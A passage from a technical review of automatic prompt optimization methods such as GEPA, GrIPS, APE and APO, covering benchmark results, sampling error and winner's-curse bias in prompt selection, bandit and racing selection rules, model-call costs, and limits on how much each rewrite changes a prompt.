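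This selection rule accounts for much of GEPA's gain. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, the full method raised the average score by 12.44 points. With the same kind of rewriting, APO's beam search raised it by 5.11 points and a greedy search by 6.05.

The prompts can become very specific. For HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, one original prompt listed only the model's input and output fields. GEPA's version includes an explanation that the first search often finds only part of the answer and that the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the first search finds the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the next query should name the region.

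Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the model's parameters. The table shows their results for Qwen3 8B. A run is one use of the whole system on one task, including the evaluation.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Original prompts | GRPO, 24,000 runs | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Combining facts | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
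| IFBench | Following instructions | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | Finding evidence for claims | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | Protecting private information | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | Mathematics | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| **Average** | | **45.23** | **48.91** | **54.85** | **3,936** |

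GEPA did better than GRPO on every benchmark except AIME, with far fewer runs. About two-thirds of its average gain came from HotpotQA and HoVer, where the system has to search in several stages and a prompt can include instructions on what to look for next. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.03 to 65.22, while TextGrad raised it to 59.14.

Most of GEPA's runs go into validation. To reach its best results, it needed between 79 and 737 training runs, which are the runs the model learns from. In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) first build a pool of 100 prompts using quick tests on small batches, then fully validate only 20 of them, compared with 30 for GEPA in their experiments. One of their two selection rules gave the best result in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) replaces the repeated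 cycle with a single analysis of a large, fixed set of runs.

Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, tested whether the feedback is worth its cost by comparing GEPA with a simple search in the style of APE. On GPT-4.1 mini, the simple search matched GEPA's average score over the same six benchmarks, with an average of 1,761 runs and $7.70, compared with 3,936 runs and $11.34 for GEPA. GEPA was 6 points better on HotpotQA and also ahead on LiveBench-Math, while the simple search did better on IFBench, PUPA and HoVer. On HoVer, the simple search first did poorly with a small budget, so Chen increased its budget to 7,068 runs. The comparison used a single random seed, but it suggests that written feedback is most useful for tasks that need several steps of reasoning, and that solved examples are often enough for others.

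Both approaches may help little when the target model lacks the necessary knowledge. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) found that structured prompt search did not significantly improve the accuracy of frontier reasoning models. On 190 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, all six optimization methods tied. Prompt search could correct errors in how a model carried out a task, but missing knowledge required a search tool or a stronger model.

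## Scoring candidates: sampling error, selection rules and cost

All four methods produce some bad prompts, so they depend on scores to pick out the good ones. A weak prompt can win by luck because each score usually comes from a few dozen labeled examples. Scoring on more examples makes this less likely but requires more model calls.

### How far a score can be off

Suppose an instruction would lead the target model to label 70% of all tweets correctly. On 32 random tweets, the model might get 19 right (59%) or 26 right (81%). The standard error measures the typical size of this deviation. For a true accuracy *p* and *n* examples, it is

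$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, this gives:

| Examples | Where a search used this number | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Smallest score set in a GPS test | 16.2 |
| 20 | Smallest score set in a GrIPS test | 10.2 |
| 32 | GPS default | 8.1 |
| 100 | GrIPS default | 4.6 |

Halving the error takes four times as many examples.

The error may be larger than the table shows for some GrIPS tasks, because GrIPS uses balanced accuracy and half of its tasks have very uneven labels. If a score set has 95 examples of one label and five of the other, each of those five changes balanced accuracy by 10 points. With 70% accuracy on both labels, the standard error is then 10.5 points instead of 4.6.

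### Why the winner's score is too high

Picking the highest of many scores biases the winner's score upward. Suppose a search has 30 candidates that all have a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on its own 32 examples. The largest of 30 independent errors is, on average, about two standard errors above zero, which here is about 16 points, so the winner would score around 86%.

In practice, the candidates usually share the same examples, which makes the bias smaller. A set of unusually easy tweets raises every score and leaves the ranking alone. Luck affects the ranking only through tweets that one candidate gets right and another gets wrong. If two equally accurate candidates differ in this way on a share *d* of the examples, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

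$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

If two candidates are each 70% accurate and make errors independently, exactly one of them is correct on 42% of examples (*d* = 0.42), and the standard error of the difference in their scores is 11.5 points on 32 examples. If *d* is only 0.10, the standard error falls to 5.6 points, and the upward bias in the best score among 30 candidates falls from about 16 points to about 8.

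Real candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for separating the two parts. Let σ be the spread of the measured scores, κ the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates, and *h*² the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. If the errors average out to zero across the candidates, then

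$$\text{real lead} = h^2 \sigma \kappa, \qquad \text{luck} = (1-h^2)\,\sigma \kappa$$

where the lead is the winner's advantage over the average candidate. The table applies this to 30 candidates whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points around 70%, assuming independent errors.

| Examples per candidate | Apparent lead (points) | Real lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 18.5 | 3.6 |
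| 100 | 12.4 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 8.7 | 7.7 |

A search with 32 examples still finds a better prompt than average, but its score greatly exaggerates the improvement.

GrIPS accepts only edits that appear to be improvements, which can make the exaggeration worse when most proposed edits are harmful. Suppose an edit lowers accuracy by 5 points and the standard error is also 5 points. The edit will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases it will appear to add 2.6 points on average, which overstates its effect by 7.6 points.

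Recent searches have produced gains that are small compared with this kind of noise. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimates that in a run of GEPA on HotpotQA, with nine candidates and 100 validation examples, the best candidate would appear at least 2.6 points better than the seed prompt half the time, even if none were really better. The observed gain was 1.3 points. In a run of another optimizer, SkillOpt, the one accepted edit raised the validation score by 0.8 points but lowered the test score by 6.2.

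A separate test set gives an unbiased estimate of the final prompt's accuracy. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that one is needed even though prompt selection does not train the model, because choosing and evaluating a prompt on the same data biases the estimate. The four original papers all use separate test examples, so luck on the score set affects which prompts they choose more than the gains they report. APO is a partial exception. With 150 test examples and 70% accuracy, reporting the best of four equally good final prompts could inflate accuracy by up to about 4 points, or less if the prompts make similar errors.

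Noise could also make a search discard its best prompt. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) checked this on 12 runs of a search for prompts that detect toxic text in several languages. In each run, the candidate with the best test score beat the prompt the search returned, by 2.1 points on average. But that lead came from luck, since it disappeared when the researchers picked the best candidate on one half of the test data and compared it with the returned prompt on the other half. The candidates within each run were practically equivalent, so the search lost little by choosing badly among them.

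### Smaller score sets bring smaller gains

Prasad and colleagues varied the size of the GrIPS score set on InstructGPT babbage, the target model. The search gained 4.27 points with 100 examples but only 1.0 point with 20. They expect further gains with more than 100 examples.

Xu and colleagues tried score sets of 8 to 128 examples for GPS. The gain generally grew with the number of examples, most clearly on tasks such as WSC and HellaSwag. They chose 32 examples because they wanted a method for people with very little labeled data. They also suggest that a larger score set might need a larger pool of candidates to be fully useful.

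Even with eight examples, GPS did much better than the handwritten prompts. This is surprising given a standard error of about 16 points, but the GPS result is an average over a group of prompts, so dropping very bad ones can raise it even if the search does not find the best one.

APO also tended to do better with more tests per candidate, from 12 up to 50. In a separate experiment, Pryzant and colleagues gave each candidate only six tests and repeated the search 12 times on each task. Final accuracy typically varied by about 1 to 2 points between runs, far less than the error in a score based on six tests. Many of the surviving candidates were probably similar in quality, as in the toxicity searches.

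### Greedy choice, top K and staged filtering

GrIPS, GPS and APE use fairly simple selection rules. The greedy version of GrIPS keeps only one instruction for the next round. The beam-search version keeps the five highest-scoring instructions, old or new, so an instruction stays in the search until five others score higher.

GPS keeps the best K prompts in each round and ranks all the stored parents at the end. Both steps score prompts on the same 32 examples, so a prompt that happens to suit those examples keeps its advantage in the final ranking.

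In APE, Zhou and colleagues filter candidates in stages. They first score every candidate on a small sample of the training data. They then score those above a threshold on a new, non-overlapping sample and update each one's average score. After several stages, they score the few remaining candidates on the entire training set.

With 50 candidates and 100 examples, for instance, the filter might work like this:

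1. Test all 50 candidates on 10 examples (500 calls).
2. Test the best 20 on another 20 examples (400 calls).
3. Test the best five on the remaining 70 (350 calls).

This takes 1,250 calls instead of 5,000. A good candidate is most likely to be rejected at the first stage, where a few unlucky examples can make it fail. At 70% accuracy, the standard error on 10 examples is 14.5 points.

### Bandit rules in APO

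APO adjusts the number of tests for each candidate as scores come in. Pryzant and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate is a machine, and each test is a pull of its lever.

Their main rule is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. At step *t*, the program tests the candidate *i* with the highest value of

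$$Q_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}}$$

Here *Q<sub>i</sub>* is the candidate's score so far and *N<sub>i</sub>* is the number of tests it has had. The second term gives a bonus to candidates with few tests, because their scores are less certain. The constant *c* sets the size of the bonus, and Pryzant and colleagues used 2.0.

APO tests a small batch of examples at each step, but the rule is easier to follow with one example at a time. After 100 tests of three candidates, the values might be:

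| Candidate | Tests | Score so far | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.48 |
| B | 20 | 0.70 | 0.96 | **1.66** |
| C | 40 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 1.28 |

The next test goes to B, although A has the best score. If *c* were 0.2, the bonuses would be a tenth as large and the test would go to A.

Another rule, successive rejects, works in rounds and drops the candidate with the lowest score after each one. With *m* candidates and a total of *B* tests, every candidate still in the search has had

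$$n_k = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\frac{1}{2}+\sum_{i=2}^{m}\frac{1}{i}} \cdot \frac{B-m}{m+1-k} \right\rceil$$

tests by the end of round *k*. For four candidates and 100 tests, this comes to 16, 21 and 31 tests after the three rounds. A more aggressive rule, sequential halving, drops half of the candidates each time.

The table shows how each rule would divide about 100 tests among four candidates, if their scores matched their true accuracies.

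| Rule | 80% accurate | 75% accurate | 65% accurate | 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| UCB with *c* = 2 | 31 | 27 | 22 | 20 |
| Successive rejects | 31 | 31 | 21 | 16 |
| Sequential halving | 37 | 37 | 12 | 12 |

Pryzant and colleagues compared these rules on two tasks, with the same average number of tests per candidate. UCB-E is a version of UCB that replaces log *t* with a constant. The figures are F1 scores.

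| Rule | Jailbreak, 25 tests | Jailbreak, 50 tests | Liar, 25 tests | Liar, 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| UCB | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| UCB-E | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Successive rejects | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Sequential halving | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

They had expected successive rejects to do best, because it is provably optimal for finding the single best candidate. They suggest that UCB did better because it kept exploring less promising candidates. Most differences between the four bandit rules are small for a test with 150 examples and three trials.

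The gap between UCB and uniform testing is larger, but better use of the tests alone can't easily explain it. With *c* at 2, UCB divides the tests fairly evenly. Doubling the number of tests barely helped the uniform rule, yet UCB with 25 tests per candidate clearly beat uniform testing with 50. Chance may account for part of the gap.

Pryzant and colleagues also tested how much APO gains from carrying four prompts into each round. They compared its beam search with a greedy search and with a single large batch of candidates, keeping the total number of calls the same.

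| Search | Jailbreak | Liar | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Greedy | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Beam | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Beam search did best on all three tasks, though only by 0.01 on Sarcasm. Greedy search did not consistently beat a single batch, so repeated rewriting helped reliably only when the search kept several prompts. A beam also helped in GrIPS.

### Choosing the best prompt with very few tests

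UCB comes from problems in which the result of every trial matters, such as choosing which advertisement to show to real customers, whereas in a prompt search only the final choice matters. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, therefore argue that UCB is poorly suited to prompt search. Their framework, TRIPLE, uses rules designed to find the best candidate within a fixed number of tests. One is sequential halving, and another, continuously reject, can drop a candidate after any test.

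In one experiment, a model wrote 30 prompts per task in the style of APE, and each selection rule had 150 calls to choose among them, or five per prompt. On 12 tasks with GPT-3.5, sequential halving picked prompts that did 15% better, in relative terms, than those from uniform testing and 5% better than those from UCB. The advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at 30 calls per prompt all the rules did about equally well.

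Two other versions of TRIPLE use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. One groups similar prompts and looks for the best group first. The other trains a small model to predict a prompt's score from its embedding. Each test also provides information about similar prompts, so the search can handle 150 candidates with only 100 calls.

Shi and colleagues also tested their selection rules in APE and APO. Each method had 150 calls per task to choose among 30 candidates, which APO produced in three rounds of ten. The table shows average accuracy over the 12 tasks.

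| Selection rule | APE (%) | APO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original (uniform for APE, UCB for APO) | 59.0 | 64.0 |
| Continuously reject | 65.7 | 68.9 |
| Prediction from embeddings | 71.6 | 72.8 |

With the original selection rules, APO is 5.0 points ahead of APE. Changing only the selection rule improves APE by 12.6 points and reduces APO's lead to 1.2 points. With so few tests, the selection rule seems to matter more than how the candidates are produced. However, Shi and colleagues picked these 12 tasks from 47 because they were neither too easy nor too hard, so the effect is probably smaller on most tasks.

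Pryzant and colleagues found UCB slightly better than halving, which seems to contradict these results. But their candidates had 25 or 50 tests each, enough to make the choice of rule matter less. The researchers also needed four good prompts for the next round, while halving concentrates tests on finding a single winner.

### Racing and other recent rules

CAPO uses racing, which tests all candidates on one block of examples at a time and drops those that fall clearly behind. Zehle and colleagues compare prompts with a paired t-test, which uses the differences between two prompts' scores on the same examples and so removes the variation caused by some examples being harder than others. They drop a prompt when enough others are significantly better to fill all the places in the next round.

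Racing saved 44% of the evaluations on average, which allowed more rounds within the same budget, but the extra rounds did not produce better prompts. With Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 73.7% with racing and 75.0% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Racing mainly helped the search find fairly good prompts sooner.

*HERO* (2026), a method for improving prompts that generate programs, also uses paired comparisons. In each round, it tests four candidates and the current prompt on the same 50 examples, then tests the candidates that need further evaluation on up to two more batches of 50. It accepts a new prompt only if the estimated improvement is more than one percentage point.

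That threshold is low compared with the likely noise. If two equally good prompts differ on 10% of the examples, the standard error of the difference between their scores is still 2.6 points after 150 examples. But as a second safeguard, *HERO* stores the promising prompts from all five rounds and compares them again in a final race.

Other researchers have changed the score set. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) estimates how noisy a task is before the search and uses that estimate to set the number of examples, which is the same for every candidate. *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2026) chooses which examples to use instead of drawing them at random. On three benchmarks, this selection could produce better prompts for the same number of calls, but the experiments covered only OPRO with one pair of models.

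### Counting the model calls

The table lists the estimated number of calls to the target model for one search on one task, based on the published settings and assuming that no search stops early.

| Method | Calculation | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| GrIPS, greedy | 10 rounds × 5 candidates × 100 examples | 5,000 |
| GrIPS, beam of five | (5 + 9 × 25) candidates × 100 examples | 23,000 |
| GPS | 6 rounds × 30 prompts × 32 examples | 5,760 |
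| APE, cost analysis | 250 candidates × 10 examples | 2,500 |
| APO, 12 tests per candidate | 168 candidates × 12, plus 21 batches of 64 | 3,360 |
| APO, 50 tests per candidate | 168 candidates × 50, plus 21 batches of 64 | 9,744 |

GrIPS needs another 100 calls to score the original instruction, but fewer in total when it stops early.

The estimate for GPS is higher than the published one. Xu and colleagues report that GPS takes the equivalent of 4,320 forward passes (single runs of the model), including those used to write the prompts. They list six rounds, a pool of 30 prompts and two passes to write each new prompt. With these settings and the default 32 examples, scoring alone would take 5,760 passes, and writing 180 prompts would bring the total to 6,120.

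Either way, GPS needs far fewer passes than learning a soft prompt, which the paper estimates takes 48,000. That figure comes from 4,000 training steps with four examples each, counting the gradient calculation as two extra passes per example. Under the higher estimate for GPS, it needs about an eighth as many passes as learning a soft prompt, compared with an eleventh in the paper.

The number of calls APE makes depends on the experiment. The figure of 250 candidates comes from Zhou and colleagues' cost analysis, but their default is 50, which would take only 500 calls if each candidate were scored on 10 examples. Shi and colleagues put the budget in APE's experiments at 900 calls. At its default settings, APE therefore probably makes the fewest calls of the four methods, mainly because it doesn't repeat the search.

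APO's first round has one parent prompt and eight candidates. Each of the other five rounds has four parents and 32 candidates, which makes 168 candidates in total. APO tests each of the 21 parents on a batch of 64 examples to find errors. If each parent has one group of errors, writing the feedback, rewritten prompts and paraphrases would add about 270 calls.

APO also rechecks the selected prompts after every round. If it used 50 examples each time, the rechecks would total 1,200 calls. Pryzant and colleagues report that a search can take more than an hour even with a small budget, partly because of limits on how fast users can call the model.

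In most of these searches, scoring candidates costs far more than writing them. In the CAPO experiments, for example, the target model used 97% of the input tokens on average and the proposal model used 3%. A better but more expensive proposal model may therefore add little to the total cost.

### What a search costs

Prasad and colleagues paid $20 to $25 to run GrIPS once on all eight tasks with InstructGPT babbage, or about $3 per task. With curie, they paid $125 to $175, or about $16 to $22 per task. All their experiments cost about $2,400, and they left out the largest InstructGPT model because of the expense.

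Zhou and colleagues found that using a larger proposal model could make APE cheaper overall, even though the largest model cost $0.02 per thousand tokens in September 2022, 50 times as much as the smallest. Smaller models that had not been trained to follow instructions tended to write until they reached the 50-token limit, and the target model had to process each instruction again for every test. At $0.02 per thousand tokens, processing a 50-token instruction in 2,500 tests would cost $2.50, compared with $0.50 for a 10-token instruction.

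Newer searches often use more tokens, so they are not always cheaper. Zehle and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a full EvoPrompt search would cost about $34 with GPT-4.1 and $300 with Claude Opus 4. With the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini, searches in Chen's 2026 comparison cost around $10 each.

### The lasting cost of a longer prompt

A search runs once, but the target model has to read the final prompt every time someone uses it, so a search that uses few tokens can still lead to high token use later. In the CAPO experiments, PromptWizard used an average of only 25,000 input tokens per search, compared with a budget of five million for the other methods, but it produced the longest prompts.

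The table compares CAPO's prompts with EvoPrompt's, using Llama 3.3 70B as the target model, to show when a longer prompt is worth its cost. The last column shows what the additional tokens would cost at GPT-4.1's 2025 price of $2 per million.

| Task | EvoPrompt | CAPO | Extra cost per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 88.7% with 28 tokens | 88.8% with 481 tokens | $906 |
| School mathematics | 50.9% with 30 tokens | 73.7% with 110 tokens | $160 |

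On the mathematics problems, 80 more tokens came with a gain of almost 23 points, but on the news task, 453 more tokens came with practically no gain. After about 37,500 news articles, those extra tokens would cost more than the $34 for an EvoPrompt search. Most of the extra length came from solved examples. Without them, CAPO reached 89.0% on the news task with 94 tokens.

CAPO tries to limit length by subtracting a penalty from each prompt's score:

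$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{accuracy} - \gamma \times \text{relative length}$$

The relative length is a prompt's token count divided by that of the longest initial prompt, and γ sets how strong the penalty is. Removing the penalty made the final mathematics prompts slightly longer, at 128 tokens, but the final news prompts shorter, at 297. Average prompt length did fall during searches with the penalty.

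Of the four methods, GrIPS is the most likely to reduce running costs, since it usually shortens the instruction. APE's instructions can also save tokens when they replace solved examples. Zhou and colleagues found that these instructions used up to ten times fewer prompt tokens than a set of five examples. APO has no penalty for length, so it can still select a rewrite that adds several sentences for a tiny gain in score.

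The cost of running a prompt depends on the length of the answers as well as the input. A short prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning may lead to much longer answers, and output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens in Zehle and colleagues' GPT-4.1 estimate. CAPO's penalty does not include answer length.

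## How far each step changes the prompt and how varied the candidates are

Scoring can only select from the prompts that a search produces. Some searches change a few words at a time while others rewrite the whole prompt, and they fail in different ways.

### What small and large changes can do

Suppose a prompt asks the model to decide whether a reviewer liked a film, and accuracy rises from 70% to 74% when the search adds the word "overall". Unless the rise is luck, the new word caused it, and everything that already worked is still in the prompt. If a model instead replaces the prompt with five new sentences and accuracy rises by the same amount, some sentences may help and others hurt, and it would take more tests to find out which.

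A small change usually alters few of the target model's answers, so a comparison of the old and new prompts has less sampling error. The old prompt's score is also a reasonable first guess for the new prompt's score. In *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, the model writes its changes as a diff, a list of text to add and remove. The new prompt then starts with the old prompt's rating, but with more uncertainty.

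Small changes can leave a search stuck, as when GrIPS reaches an instruction that only two simultaneous edits would improve. A larger rewrite can make both edits at once, but it can also change the task, as APO did when it turned a prompt about jailbreaks into one about child grooming.

### Measuring changes and variety

The simplest measure of a change is edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one prompt into another. Changing "liked the film" to "enjoyed the movie" gives a distance of 2. Dividing the distance by the number of words in the longer prompt makes changes to short and long prompts comparable.

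Edit distance ignores meaning. Embedding distance tries to capture it by comparing the vectors *u* and *v* that an embedding model produces for the two texts:

$$\text{distance} = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction. "Liked the film" and "enjoyed the movie" should be close together, although two of the three words differ. The average distance over all pairs of candidates measures how varied the group is.

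The third measure is the spread of the candidates' scores, usually their standard deviation. If *n* candidates have true accuracies that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best one has an expected accuracy of

$$\mu + \kappa_n \sigma$$

where κ<sub>n</sub> is, as before, the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws, about 2.25 for 50 candidates. A group with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 6 points should have a best candidate at about 73.5%. A group with a mean of 68% and a standard deviation of 2 points should reach only 72.5%, although its average candidate is much better.

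Sampling error widens the spread of measured scores. If the errors are independent, with a standard error of 4.6 points, as with 100 examples, a measured standard deviation of 5 points implies a true standard deviation of only about 2, since √(5² − 4.6²) ≈ 2.

### One seed prompt and three proposal steps

Pryzant and colleagues show how three proposal steps changed the seed prompt for the Liar task: APE's request for a paraphrase, an editor trained by reinforcement learning to make phrase edits like those of GrIPS, and APO. The last column of the table gives the edit distance from the full seed prompt, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

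| Proposal step | What the model must decide | What it should consider | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | "whether the Statement is a lie (Yes) or not (No)" | "Context and other information" | – |
| Paraphrase | Whether the statement is "untrue (Yes) or true (No)" | Context and "any additional information" | 16 |
| Phrase edits | "whether is a lie (Yes) the Statement or not (No)" | "Context and other supporting details" | 8 |
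| APO | Whether the statement is "true (Yes) or false (No)" | Context, sources and "potential biases of the speaker" | 11 |

The paraphrase changed the most words but kept the meaning. The phrase editor changed the fewest and broke the grammar, although a reader can still guess the task. APO was the only one to add a criterion, the speaker's biases, and the only one to reverse the labels.

Edit distance is therefore a poor measure of how much a prompt's meaning has changed. Embedding distance would probably rank the paraphrase closer to the seed, but it might not reflect the reversed labels, since the two prompts share a topic and most of their important words. The reversal matters even more because the new instruction contradicted the prompt's two solved examples, in which "Yes" still meant a lie.

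Paraphrases can change the task too. For the hate speech task, the paraphrased question was whether the text was "offensive", which covers many insults that are not hate speech. The phrase editor reduced the original question to "Hate speech following text?"

### How varied the candidates were

Xu and colleagues concluded that back-translation and gap-filling did not produce enough variety for the GPS search. Yet back-translation did nearly as well on average as T5's freer rewriting, and its prompt for CB matched the score of T5's prompt with fewer than half as many word changes. Low variety may be a better explanation for gap-filling's poor results, although gap-filling's different scoring rule could also be responsible.

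Zhou and colleagues added further rounds to APE in case the first batch of instructions lacked variety or contained no good ones. The formula for the best candidate suggests why these rounds improved the candidates overall but rarely the best one. Variations on the top instructions raise the mean score, but they also resemble one another, so the spread of scores is likely to shrink.

Pryzant and colleagues observed much more variety in grammar and meaning in APO's prompts than in those of the other two methods, though they acknowledged that the variety sometimes did more harm than good. They based the comparison on a few printed examples and did not measure distances between prompts, so the evidence shows what kinds of change APO can make but not how often it makes them.

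A search can also preserve variety by choosing which prompts to keep. GEPA does this with its Pareto set, and crossover, as in EvoPrompt, can then combine the differences between the remaining prompts. Neither method prevents a single rewrite from changing a prompt too much.

### Limiting the number of changed words

APO leaves the size of each change to the model. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GPO (Gradient-inspired LLM-based Prompt Optimizer), which limits the size of each change and lowers that limit during the search. At each step, the proposal model receives the current prompt and its score, a few task examples, and the most similar earlier prompts, measured by embedding similarity, with their scores. The request for a better prompt includes the sentence "You are allowed to change up to {number} words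 in the current prompt."

The number falls to about 20% of its starting value along a cosine curve. With a starting limit *L*, a search of *T* steps and the usual cosine formula, the limit at step *t* is

$$L_t = 0.2L + 0.4L\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

The table shows this for an invented starting limit of 50 words, with a straight-line decrease for comparison.

| Share of the search completed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
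|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine limit (words) | 50 | 44 | 30 | 16 | 10 |
| Linear limit (words) | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The cosine curve allows large changes for longer at the start and limits the search to small ones sooner near the end. Tang and colleagues argue that a search benefits from exploring first and making finer adjustments later.

The tests of the limits used four BIG-Bench tasks: following directions, recommending films, counting objects and sorting words. The table shows average accuracy over three runs, with the proposal model named before the target model. "Warm-up" means the limit starts low and rises during the first 5% of steps.

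| Limit on changed words | GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B (%) | GPT-4, Llama 2 7B (%) | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.61 | 43.17 | 66.37 |
| Fixed | 43.09 | 43.66 | 66.91 |
| Linear decrease | 42.86 | 44.03 | 67.10 |
| Cosine decrease | 43.75 | 44.97 | 67.80 |
| Cosine decrease with warm-up | 41.29 | 43.13 | 66.37 |

The cosine limit did best with all three pairs of models, scoring 1.1 to 1.8 points higher than no limit. A fixed limit accounted for about half a point of this gain. These gains are small, and the scores seem noisy, since warm-up lowered accuracy by 2.5 points with the first pair of models even though it affects very few steps.

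Limiting the changes helped, but telling the model to edit the prompt did not. Tang and colleagues compared the requests "Modify the current prompt" and "Write a new improved prompt". Without warm-up, the second did better under every kind of limit and with every pair of models, by up to 1.1 points. The table uses these results.

### Limiting sentences and edits

Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *DLPO* that TextGrad's prompts looked entirely different after a single update, and that repeated searches on school mathematics problems reached very different results. *DLPO* limits how many sentences the model can add, delete or change in one step. If the model has more changes to make than the limit allows, it has to choose the most important ones.

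They combined this with a rule that leaves some sentences alone. For a prompt with *S* sentences and a setting *p*, the number of sentences to keep unchanged is

$$K = \lceil pS \rceil$$

If a prompt has ten sentences and *p* is 0.4, the model has to keep four of them. Together, the two rules made the searches more stable on school mathematics and object counting. On two other sets of mathematics problems, searches with a decreasing limit found good prompts faster than searches with a fixed limit of one sentence per step. One sentence is the smallest possible limit, so the advantage may have come simply from allowing larger changes early on.

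Agents can also get their instructions from a skill, a document they read before starting a task. In *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes edits that add, delete or replace text in such a document. The model ranks the edits by expected usefulness, and the program applies only the top few, normally four at first and two later. The program accepts the new version only if its validation score is strictly higher, and it shows the model the rejected edits so that it can avoid repeating them.

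With GPT-5.5 as both the proposal and target model, the limit improved results on all three benchmarks in the test:

| Limit on edits per step | Question answering (%) | Spreadsheets (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 75.7 | 57.3 |
| Cosine decrease (default) | 87.1 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| Constant | 87.3 | 80.7 | 62.1 |

Here a constant limit did slightly better than a cosine decrease, the opposite of Tang and colleagues' result. The two results don't establish which schedule is better. In a separate comparison of limits, the default of four edits scored 56.5% on mathematics, 4.8 points below the figure in the table. That difference is larger than the benefit of having a limit at all, so the mathematics results provide little evidence about the limit or its schedule.

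The final skill documents contained only one to four accepted edits. Most proposed changes therefore never reached the deployed version, and a person could review the accepted ones individually. But the limit applies to the number of edits, so a single edit can still add a long passage.

### GRACE: checking updates and compressing the prompt

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Loss, No Gain*, try to control rewriting without limiting the number of changes. Their method, GRACE, makes one new prompt per step and uses two "gates":

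1. The proposal model receives three examples that the target model got wrong and three that it got right. It has to fix the errors while keeping what already works.
2. The program tests the new prompt on a validation set and rejects it if the score does not improve.

After five rejections in a row, the model compresses the prompt. It merges or removes repeated points and replaces rules for particular cases with more general advice. The program accepts this shorter version without requiring a better score, so GRACE can move on from a prompt that no single update improves. A search has at most 80 steps.

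The paper traces GRACE, OPRO and APO on CB, the task of judging whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the prompts and DeepSeek-V3 answered the questions. The percentages in the traces correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 56 test examples, so the table gives those numbers instead. All three searches started from the same two-sentence prompt, which scored 50.

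| Method | Step | Main change to the prompt | Correct answers out of 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 3 | Asks about both stated and implied meaning | 53 |
| GRACE | 5 | Adds rules for opinions, conditions and references (rejected) | 51 |
| GRACE | 9 | Compresses the advice from step 3 | 53 |
| GRACE | 13 | Adds a broad mention of beliefs and hypothetical cases | 54 |
| OPRO | 4 | Checks for support first, then for contradiction | 51 |
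| OPRO | 16 | Makes the same checks in stronger words | 51 |
| OPRO | 20 | Makes the same checks in different words | 50 |
| APO | 1 | Adds a step-by-step guide to negation, doubt and questions | 53 |
| APO | 2 | Adds rules for rhetorical questions, with invented examples | 52 |
| APO | 6 | Adds finer rules about intentions and definitions | 51 |

OPRO hardly changed the prompt's meaning after step 4. The test for support went from "logically necessary" to "definitively confirms" and then to "logically inescapable". APO added more new material, but after the first step it increasingly wrote rules that seem to come from individual errors. One rule is that a person who did not plan to go somewhere may still have gone, which is true but probably applies to very few examples.

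These traces illustrate the trade-off well, but they are weak evidence about the final scores. The best GRACE and APO prompts in the table differ by only one correct answer. The traces also include only selected steps. In the main results, APO's final prompt got 54 of 56 answers right, more than any APO prompt in the trace, and GRACE's final prompt got all 56.

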